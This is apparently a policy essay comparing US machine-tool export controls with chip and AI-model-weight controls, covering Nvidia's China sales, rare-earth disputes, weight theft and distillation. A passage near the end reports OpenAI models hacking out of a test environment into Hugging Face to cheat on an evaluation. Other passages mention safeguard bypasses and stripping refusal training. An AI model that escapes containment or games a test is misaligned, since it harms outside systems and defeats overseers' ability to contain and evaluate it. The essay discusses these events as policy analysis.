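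"Driven out of business" also overstates what happened. In 2009 Watts and colleagues counted 20 companies making five-axis machines in the United States, and about 550 machine-tool firms of all kinds. Many had changed owners. The German group MAG had bought Cincinnati Machine, Fadal and Giddings & Lewis, and Italy's Camozzi had bought Ingersoll's machine-tool business after a bankruptcy, but all four acquired businesses kept their American factories. Watts and colleagues attributed the Japanese and German lead to lower production costs, partnerships between government and industry, and heavy spending on research. Their study came from the agency that runs the export controls, which had some reason to look for other causes, although it also recommended loosening the controls.

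Domestic sales, which need no export licence, are better evidence than opinion of whether export controls hurt American producers. Between 2005 and 2008, their domestic sales of five-axis machines fell 19 per cent, from $242 million to $195 million, while their exports of these machines rose 38 per cent, from $42 million to $58 million. About 80 per cent of the five-axis models that American distributors sold were imports, mostly Japanese and German. Federal agencies were also buying more from those distributors, and some producers complained that certain government sites preferred foreign machines.

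### Licences that nobody used

The controls could still have done damage on a smaller scale. The only detailed figures, from the 2009 study, look reassuring at first. BIS approved 84.8 per cent of the five-axis applications it processed from 2001 to 2007, and only two applicants withdrew because the delay had lost them the sale.

Exporters shipped far fewer machines than these approvals allowed. BIS issued 148 five-axis licences from 2004 to 2007, and exporters had used 34 of them, or 23 per cent, when the study appeared. They had shipped machines worth $23.4 million, out of $62.6 million authorised. But one company held 90 of the licences and had used six. The other companies had used 28 of their 58, or 48 per cent, which is about the usual rate for all the goods BIS licenses. Applicants do not need an order before they apply, so an unused licence may mean only that an enquiry did not lead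 to a sale. Most licences also last two years, so exporters still had time to use some of the later ones.

Producers told BIS that customers often cancelled after the licence came through, or bought a competitor's machine. One Chinese customer gave up after a seven-month wait, and also thought the licence conditions too extreme. Yet licensed orders from China did comparatively well, with exporters using 14 of the 22 licences issued for China in those four years. If the process was putting people off, it was probably doing so before a licence was issued. BIS issued nine licences for China in 2006 and three in 2007, which Watts and colleagues took as a sign that exporters had stopped trying. With numbers this small, a change of plan at one company could also explain the drop.

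Licensing records leave out companies that never apply and Chinese factories that never ask an American company for a quotation. The approval rate can therefore mislead, because if exporters apply only for sales they are confident will be approved, a stricter system will produce a higher approval rate than a more lenient one.

### The $95.8 million estimate

BIS asked producers about lost sales. Three-quarters said that export controls hurt them, especially in China, and together they estimated that the controls had cost them $95.8 million in five-axis sales between 2005 and 2008. One company accounted for $65 million of this. The estimated loss comes to about $24 million a year, more than twice the value of licensed exports of these machines, which was about $10 million a year.

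The loss looks much smaller beside everything else these companies sold.

| What the 20 producers sold, 2005–08 | Total ($ million) | Estimated lost sales as a share | The same, without the largest claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-axis exports | 202 | 47% | 15% |
| All five-axis machines | 1,143 | 8% | 3% |
| Everything, including parts and services | 11,224 | 0.9% | 0.3% |

Producers may have overestimated their lost sales, because they knew the government would use the survey to decide whether to relax the controls, and because a company that loses an order to a German rival can rarely be sure why. The estimate could also be too low, because it left out companies that had already stopped making five-axis machines, as well as the spare parts and servicing that follow a sale. In 2008, producers earned about a third of their revenue from things other than finished machines.

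Trade data allow a rough check on producers' estimates of their losses. The United States' share of world exports in the relevant categories fell from 7.5 per cent in 2002 to 4.3 per cent in 2007. If the country had kept its 2002 share, it would have exported about $1,280 million worth of these machines in 2007 instead of $740 million. Even if producers' losses were five times their estimates, the controls would explain less than a quarter of that $540 million gap. Most machines in these categories needed no licence, and five-axis machines shipped under licence made up only 2.5 per cent of American exports in the narrower categories that included them.

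A weaker version of Lewis's claim is still plausible. The controls probably cost a few American companies a modest but valuable business in China, and the largest claimant may have lost a great deal, but the controls did not bring down the industry. The growth in five-axis exports came largely from sales to France, Canada, Italy, Denmark and South Korea, where American companies needed no licence. Licensed exports fell from $10.9 million in 2005 to $10.1 million in 2007, while China was the world's fastest-growing market.

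Lewis gives better examples elsewhere of controls hurting exporters. American limits on encryption software let foreign companies take customers from American ones until the government lifted the limits in 1999. The American companies then recovered and came to dominate the market. The satellite makers he also mentions never regained their share. Toolmakers had been losing market share for other reasons, so relaxing the controls could not have restored their position as it did for the software companies.

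### How a lost sale becomes a looser rule

Foreign competitors used the American rules as a selling point. Watts and colleagues report that several European toolmakers advertised at trade shows that buyers could avoid long American licence reviews and burdensome conditions by choosing a European machine. At the 2007 show in Hanover, American exporters complained about losing sales to Swiss companies, whose government issued licences within weeks. One American producer told BIS that its machines needed "an extraordinary amount of appeal" to offset the burden customers expected. Satellite makers similarly advertised their products as "ITAR-free", meaning not subject to American rules on arms exports.

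Exporters have an advantage in argument even when their case is weak, because they can give their government the customer's name and the price of a lost sale, while officials cannot point to a weapon that was never built or was built later. The foreign-availability test also gives exporters a legal way to make their case. The Association for Manufacturing Technology, the toolmakers' trade group, supplied data on Chinese and Taiwanese machines that helped prompt the 2009 study. Its lobbyist, Paul Freedenberg, had run the Commerce Department's export controls in the late 1980s.

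The toolmakers waited until 2013 to benefit from the accuracy limit they wanted. Five-axis machines made up less than a tenth of machine sales for most of the 20 producers, so few had much reason to lobby hard. Nearly all of Nvidia's sales, by contrast, are of the kinds of product the chip rules cover, and its chief executive could make his case to the president in person.

### The H20 and the H200

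In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped exports of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 limits. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and supply contracts it could no longer use, about 47 times what American toolmakers estimated they had lost in four years. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president, and the government lifted the ban after three months, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia reported H20 sales of only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

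After a summit with Xi Jinping, China's president, Trump then said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing power, and BIS changed its licence policy in January 2026. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the decision followed months of lobbying by Huang, and that Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

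In return, the government took 25 per cent through an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia brought them into the United States, where they incurred the tariff, before sending them on to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why Nvidia did not ship them directly. CoCom's members never charged for an exception in this way, and the charge gives the government a financial interest in approving sales that it is supposed to judge on security grounds.

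Commerce officials seem to have been keen to approve exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed his staff to speed up approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). But few chips were shipped at first. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

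Sales then picked up briefly. Colette Kress, who became Nvidia's interim chief executive when Huang resigned, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. She said it was no longer shipping them, but gave no reason. If the tariff applied to the full sale price, the government collected about $600 million.

The most likely obstacle was the Chinese authorities' refusal to approve large-scale imports. Reuters reported that this had left about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, although several internet companies had each received about 10,000. But at $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for only 96,000 chips, so either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the Hong Kong stock as sold or the stock was smaller than reported.

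### The case for selling and the case against

Nvidia says that selling older chips to China serves American security because it keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology and gives Chinese companies less reason to buy Huawei's chips. Huawei would then have less money and fewer demanding customers to learn from. Caputo and Curi (2026) report in *Scoop*, for the news site Axios, that Huang had largely convinced Trump and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Huang also objected to losing the market itself, calling the loss "a disservice to our country" in an April interview quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

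The machine-tool record supports this argument. Chinese toolmakers could buy good controllers from Siemens and Fanuc, and after two decades they still do not make enough good ones themselves. Lewis takes a similar view of chips. In his CSIS article, he argued for exporting chips but not the equipment to make them, because the equipment controls had set China back by years while the chip controls only encouraged Chinese investment.

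Opponents of the sales want to deny Chinese laboratories computing power, which they see as the laboratories' main constraint. If the 879,000 American chips that the Commerce Department approved in six months were all H200s, they would have had about 45 per cent more computing power than everything Huawei shipped in 2025. Sales on that scale could hurt Huawei, but only by giving Chinese AI companies much more computing power than Huawei can supply. Nvidia's argument therefore depends on the judgement that slowing Chinese chipmakers in the 2030s is worth more than slowing Chinese AI companies now.

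Selling chips to keep China dependent on American technology also works only if Beijing lets the chips in. China's government allowed imports of foreign machine tool controllers for decades, but it has restricted imports of the H200 to reduce that dependence, even though Chinese companies need more computing power.

Nvidia has not suffered the fate that Lewis attributes to the toolmakers. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the same quarter, 103 per cent more than a year earlier, and the licensed sales to China made up about 2 per cent of it. Demand elsewhere exceeds what the company can supply, so it can sell the chips it cannot sell in China to other buyers. American toolmakers did not have this excess demand. The later danger for Nvidia is that Huawei grows strong in its protected home market and then competes abroad, as Chinese toolmakers now do in Russia.

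The company is at least preparing for a market with more controls. In November it set up a board committee on national security policy, export controls and trade risk. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", Bloomberg reported.

### The dispute inside the administration

The Commerce Department both promotes and licenses American exports, and the two jobs conflict. In 1994 its officials supported the sale of used machine tools to CATIC while the armed services objected. A similar dispute arose in 2026 over companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. Caputo and Curi, citing six unnamed high-level sources, write that Trump approved action against them in May, in August and on 5 November, and that each time Lutnick's department failed to carry it out. At the November meeting Lutnick warned that the measures "will start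 a trade war with China". Others replied that China was already doing what he feared. A department spokesperson denied that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had confronted Lutnick, and did not immediately comment on the rest.

Within three weeks the department had issued its remote-access rule and put Megaspeed on the Entity List. The espionage scandal around Alice Huang probably did more to prompt these steps than any change in the security argument, since officials had already seen a classified warning about her in May. Bessent had pushed for action against diversion but did not want to stop the licensed trade as well. He said on 20 November that the United States needed no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips for China (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

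### The affiliates rule and China's rare earths

Lutnick's fear of Chinese retaliation had a basis in the events of the previous autumn. The Entity List used to cover only the companies it named, so a listed company could buy through a subsidiary with a different name. BIS closed this gap with a rule published on 30 September 2025. The restrictions would apply automatically to any company at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies (Federal Register, 2025). Their shares would be added together, so a firm owned 20 per cent by one listed company and 30 per cent by another would face the same licence requirements as its owners. Exporters would have to find out who owned their customers, which can be very hard in China.

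China responded in October with its broadest controls yet on rare earths, a group of 17 metals. It refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The new rules added five metals to the controlled list and, for the first time, covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. The United States had long claimed similar power over foreign-made chips through its foreign direct product rule.

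China had restricted mineral exports before. In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment, China barred exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms makers use. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which go into the strong magnets in electric cars and missiles. The October measures were a response to the wider trade dispute between the two governments as well as to the affiliates rule.

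After the Trump–Xi summit, BIS suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November 2025, and China suspended its October controls and its ban on gallium and the other materials, also for a year. The commercial pressure came from a foreign government and fell on American carmakers and arms companies that had no stake in the chip trade. The Soviet Union never had comparable leverage over CoCom's members.

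Under the terms of BIS's suspension, the affiliates rule would have returned automatically on 10 November 2026. On 5 November, the day Trump reportedly approved action against chip diversion, BIS postponed the rule's return by two months in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The US and Chinese governments held a trade call the next day, according to *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), so the call can only have confirmed that part of the arrangement. On 9 November, China announced a matching extension of its suspension of new rare-earth controls, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported.

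| Measure | Imposed by | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List restrictions on affiliates | United States | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| October 2025 controls on five more rare earths and on foreign goods containing Chinese ones | China | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | China | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
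| April 2025 licences for seven rare earths | China | In force |

China's response later that month was a small test of Lutnick's warning. The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November, and the Entity List additions followed on the 23rd. The next day China's commerce ministry extended its suspension of the ban on gallium and the other materials (Wang, 2026, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items*). China had not retaliated with minerals by early December, but it had only two months before it had to decide again.

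BIS estimated that the suspension would reduce licence applications by just 245 in a year, but that figure, like the toolmakers' applications, counts only sales for which somebody would have sought permission. Until the rule returns, a subsidiary that is not itself on the list can buy many American goods without a licence, and BIS will have no application recording the purchase.

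## What carries over to model weights

Most disputes over export controls concern physical goods, but the control-list entries for machine tools also cover software, drawings and know-how. These are the closest precedent for model weights because they are also information that a seller can transfer without shipping anything through customs.

### Software, drawings and know-how

Entry 2D002 on the US control list covers software that lets an electronic device steer more than four axes at once. Without this entry, a buyer could import an ordinary computer and load the program separately. Entry 2E001 covers technology for developing a listed machine, and 2E002 covers technology for producing one. "Technology" includes drawings, specifications, instructions and training. A company can export it by e-mail, by telephone or by explaining a process to a visitor. If it explains the process to a foreign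 engineer in the United States, US law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country.

The entries cover only the knowledge that enables a machine to meet the threshold. A drawing of the spindle that makes a mill precise enough to be listed needs a licence, while a drawing of its sheet-metal cover does not. Published information and basic research are exempt.

In 1976 a Pentagon advisory panel chaired by J. Fred Bucy, a senior executive at Texas Instruments, argued that export controls should mainly target know-how. Its report to the secretary of defence called control of design and manufacturing know-how "absolutely vital" (Defense Science Board, 1976). The panel reasoned that a purchased machine ages, but a buyer who learns to make machines can keep improving them. It ranked sales by how much teaching they involved, with complete factories, joint ventures and training programmes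 near the top and products sold without technical help near the bottom. Officials could therefore relax controls on many finished goods if they guarded the teaching and the most important production equipment.

Congress adopted the idea in 1979 and told the Pentagon to list militarily critical technologies. The list ran to hundreds of pages, which made it a poor guide to which technologies mattered most.

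Controls on know-how have a mixed record. Soviet agencies obtained a good deal of what the Bucy panel wanted to protect. The Congressional Research Service (1982) listed computer designs and complete industrial processes for microelectronics among their gains. Yet Soviet factories had trouble using them, and other copied designs also took years to put to use. Abdul Qadeer Khan copied centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch engineering company in the mid-1970s, but Pakistan did not enrich uranium to weapons grade until the early 1980s, and it needed a great deal of European equipment to do so.

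The government had little success restricting publication. In 1982 Pentagon objections led scientists to withdraw about 100 papers from an optics conference in San Diego. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that year that open scientific exchange accounted for little of the loss of technology, and in 1985 President Reagan ordered that basic research stay unrestricted unless classified. In the 1990s the government investigated Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, after copies spread abroad. His supporters printed the source code as a book, which anyone could legally export and scan. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996.

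Model weights are as easy to copy as a technical drawing, but they work like a finished machine. A thief could use them without training engineers, so the West could not count on the kind of difficulty the Soviets had in using some of the technology they stole. The Bucy panel, however, would probably have worried more about the developer's training methods, code and data, because these would help a rival build the next model, while the weights would give it only the current one.

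### The weights rule of January 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule controlled weights under a new entry, 4E091. It covered models that had taken at least 10²⁶ operations to train, a figure that President Biden's 2023 order on AI had used to decide which developers must report to the government. An H200 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so at full speed:

10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 10¹¹ seconds, or about 28 million chip-hours

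A cluster of 100,000 H200s could reach the threshold in about 12 days, or perhaps a month at realistic speeds. Training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on comparable chips, roughly a tenth of the threshold.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controlled only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and exempted those less powerful than the best open model. This exemption was a kind of automatic foreign-availability test, since the controls would loosen whenever someone published a better model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that excluding published weights left most open development uncontrolled. That is true, but controlling weights that anyone can download would have accomplished nothing.

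Exporters of covered weights needed a licence for almost any destination and faced a presumption of denial. Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries and places, including Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, could use a licence exception if they met certain conditions. Under a new foreign direct product rule, weights that a foreign company had trained abroad on advanced chips made with American technology also counted as American exports, much as a Taiwanese chip can. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS later justified its reversal by citing the burden on industry and diplomatic tension with countries that the rule had put in a second tier.

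Companies were due to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025, but BIS had already told its officials not to enforce it, as Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* explains. The rule is therefore no evidence about whether a control on weights would work.

### The 18-day control on access

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that officials had reportedly heard of a way to bypass the models' safeguards and use their full hacking abilities.

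The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. The department withdrew the requirement on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

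The legal basis was weak. Under BIS's long-standing advice on renting out chips, which also applied to software, access alone was not an export if the customer received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown also points out that controlled technology has to be needed to develop, produce or use some other item, as a spindle drawing is needed to produce a mill, and the letter did not name such an item. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, neither the statute nor the regulations establish that access to a model is an export. A customer with staff in Canada sued, but the withdrawal left the court with less to decide.

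Since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rescinded the 2025 rule in November, no entry on the US control list has named model weights. However, the licence conditions for H200 sales to China restrict who may receive weights trained on those chips. The June letters are a precedent for acting against a single company. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical criteria in a temporary category of the control list, so that developers would know in advance which models concern the government. Congress has considered a Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clear authority over use through a network.

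China went further on paper on 16 October, when its government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Models with two trillion or more parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), or with certain world-leading abilities, could need permission for export (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*). The draft would cover companies that install such models abroad but not foreigners who use them through a website or programming interface (AsiaOne, 2026, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*). It would therefore control copies of the models but not remote access, which the American letter restricted.

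### How weights and their abilities spread

| Route | What the recipient gets | Can the developer stop it later? | US law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | The weights | No | No licence needed |
| Theft or leak | The weights, perhaps without the owner knowing | No | A crime in most cases, under laws on hacking and trade secrets |
| Use through an interface | The model's answers | Yes, by closing the account | No licence needed for most users |
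| Distillation | A new model trained on those answers | Only by withholding further answers | Usually a breach of the developer's terms, and officials have threatened sanctions |

**Open release** currently spreads the most capable weights, and the leading open models are mostly Chinese. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, depending on the measure. The Institute compared Chinese models from mid-April with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July, was a clear advance on those Chinese models. Three independent rankings put it among the top three models, open or closed, though Moonshot said it trailed the best closed ones.

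Later events may have widened the gap again. The Chinese company Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but has not yet done so. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely. With yearly releases, Moonshot's newest model would be six months old on average, up from three months with releases every six months. That would add about three months to its average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier on release day as it is now.

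**Theft** would give a rival the best closed models with no lag. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about four and a half hours. In a 2024 study, RAND, an American research institute, described 38 ways an attacker could try to steal a developer's weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the building. It judged that no company could yet withstand the most capable state attackers.

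Two early leaks of model weights came from people who had permission to hold them. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA weights with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024 an employee of a customer of the French developer Mistral leaked an older Mistral model. Both developers knew who their approved recipients were, but that did not help them get the weights back.

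Training know-how has leaked too. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. An export licence officer would have had no way to see him copy the material into a notes application, save it as PDF files and upload them to a personal account.

**Use through an interface** gives a customer the model's abilities without its weights. The developer keeps a record of each request and can refuse later ones. But a foreign engineer who asks the right questions might receive information that would need a licence if an American company sent it as a drawing. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that officials have largely neglected this problem. Entry 2E001 was written for human consultants, but a model can in effect do a consultant's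 work without anyone applying for a licence.

**Distillation** lets a company train a rival model on the outputs of one it can use through an interface. In its original form, a smaller model learns to match the probabilities that a larger one gives to every possible next word. Commercial interfaces seldom reveal all of these, so a company usually trains on questions and the larger model's written answers instead. This saves much of the cost of finding out which answers are good. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform to distil American models on a large scale.

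It is unclear how much distillation contributes. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doubted that it could explain Kimi K3's performance, although his employer would benefit from blaming it. The researcher Nathan Lambert also thinks that people overstate its effect and that newer training methods depend on it less. The best evidence that it matters is the delay at Z.AI, which one of the people The Business Times cites attributed partly to better American safeguards against distillation. The same person said that the new limits on overseas computing power could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. If that person is right about the safeguards, measures that companies adopted to protect their business are slowing a competitor much as an export control would.

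### Machine-tool features and their counterparts

A machine tool's threshold depends on a property that the maker can test. Training operations are harder to check because the file doesn't show how many were used, so an official would have to rely on the developer's records. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. China's parameter limit is easier to enforce, since anyone with the file can count the parameters, but it has the same weakness as the five-axis count. In November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models with two to three trillion. If so, a model well below the Chinese limit can match some of those above it.

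Supply is concentrated for closed models, as it was for some precision machine tools, but not for open ones. A few American companies have the strongest models, so the US government can control those weights without a body like CoCom. But most of the leading open-weight models come from companies subject to Chinese law. A US rule could stop American developers from publishing their weights, and buyers could then turn to Chinese suppliers, as machine tool buyers turned to Swiss and German ones.

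Customs inspection has no direct counterpart for model weights. The nearest equivalent is a limit on how much data can leave the developer's systems. If a company's secure network lets out at most 10 gigabytes a day, a two-terabyte file would take 200 days to leave, which gives the company time to notice. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced an early form of this limit. As with Toshiba Machine, the check depends on the company, but here the company has a strong incentive to enforce it.

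Stolen weights need no servicing, so a developer cannot hamper a thief by refusing spare parts, but the thief does need chips to run them. A two-terabyte model would fit in the memory of about 15 H200s (141 gigabytes each), which fill two ordinary servers. Chip controls cannot stop a government from running one stolen copy, but they can limit how many people use it at once. A developer that keeps the weights and sells only access has more power than any toolmaker had, because it can end the service at any moment. Anthropic's shutdown in June showed this power, and also how imprecise it is when a company cannot tell its customers apart.

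The locks on machine tools do have a counterpart for model weights. A developer can send encrypted weights to a customer's data centre and release the key only after verifying that the chips there are genuine and running approved software. The weights are readable only inside the protected part of the chip. Like Mazak's relocation detector, this lets the maker refuse to reactivate its product in a new place. The protection fails completely if an attacker obtains one unencrypted copy, whereas somebody who defeats the lock on a milling machine still has only one machine. Developers of open-weight models have no similar lock. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can quickly remove this training. Uren reports that researchers showed this in May 2026.

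### The case for control and the replies

Supporters of controls stress that publication cannot be undone. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that developers cannot recall open weights and that users can get around the models' safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI models hacked their way out of a test environment and into the company Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test, and Uren expects open-weight models to be capable of similar attacks soon. On this view, even a delay of four to seven months is worthwhile, because defenders can use the stronger closed models to repair their software first.

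Uren nevertheless opposes a ban, partly because an open model helped Hugging Face respond to the attack. The company needed an AI model to analyse the attack, but the leading closed models refused to process real attack code. It ran Z.AI's open GLM 5.2 on its own computers instead and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. A supporter of controls could answer that the developers of closed models should have given trusted defenders an unrestricted version, as the second June letter did for some organisations. But a company that needs such a model in an emergency may not be on the list of trusted defenders.

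Other opponents make the foreign-availability argument. An August article in Just Security argues that ending American open releases would probably not slow China and would move universities, start-ups and governments elsewhere onto Chinese models. Another essay there warns that controls on open models would require developers to check every customer, "destroying the core of open access". Both objections are strong against a rule that covers open weights, but much weaker against the narrower 2025 design, which applied only to weights that developers already kept secret. Because those weights were not for release anyway, such a rule costs little in sales. It also adds little protection, since a thief would not apply for a licence. Its main effect would have been on authorised transfers, such as copies for foreign branches and data centres.

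The constitutional objection comes from the encryption disputes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that fought the encryption controls, argues that restrictions on AI models raise the same concerns as the rules that courts rejected in the 1990s, when judges recognised code as speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) replies that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Programmers write and read source code, but nobody can read an argument in a model's weights, which can run to two trillion numbers. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026), Vagle considers the question unsettled and recommends that any licensing system include protections for speech anyway. This is sensible because the government may have to defend its rule in court, though it would slow licensing.

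A middle position is to regulate developers before they release a model. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but wants their developers to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels, like anyone else. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise argues that export controls can help only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. For Chinese models, the US government can restrict access to the chips used for training and the interfaces used for distillation, but it cannot control the release.

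Beijing has power over that moment but has not decided how to use it. Its October draft would simplify licences for exporting open-source technology and leave out anything already published. Chinese companies have commercial reasons to keep publishing. Zixuan Li of Z.AI told ChinaTalk in 2025 that openness was necessary "for people to use our models". But *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) notes that Xi Jinping's July speech called for both openness and "security and controllability". Consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. Until the final rules appear, a Chinese developer with a model above two trillion parameters can't be sure whether it will need a licence to publish its next one.
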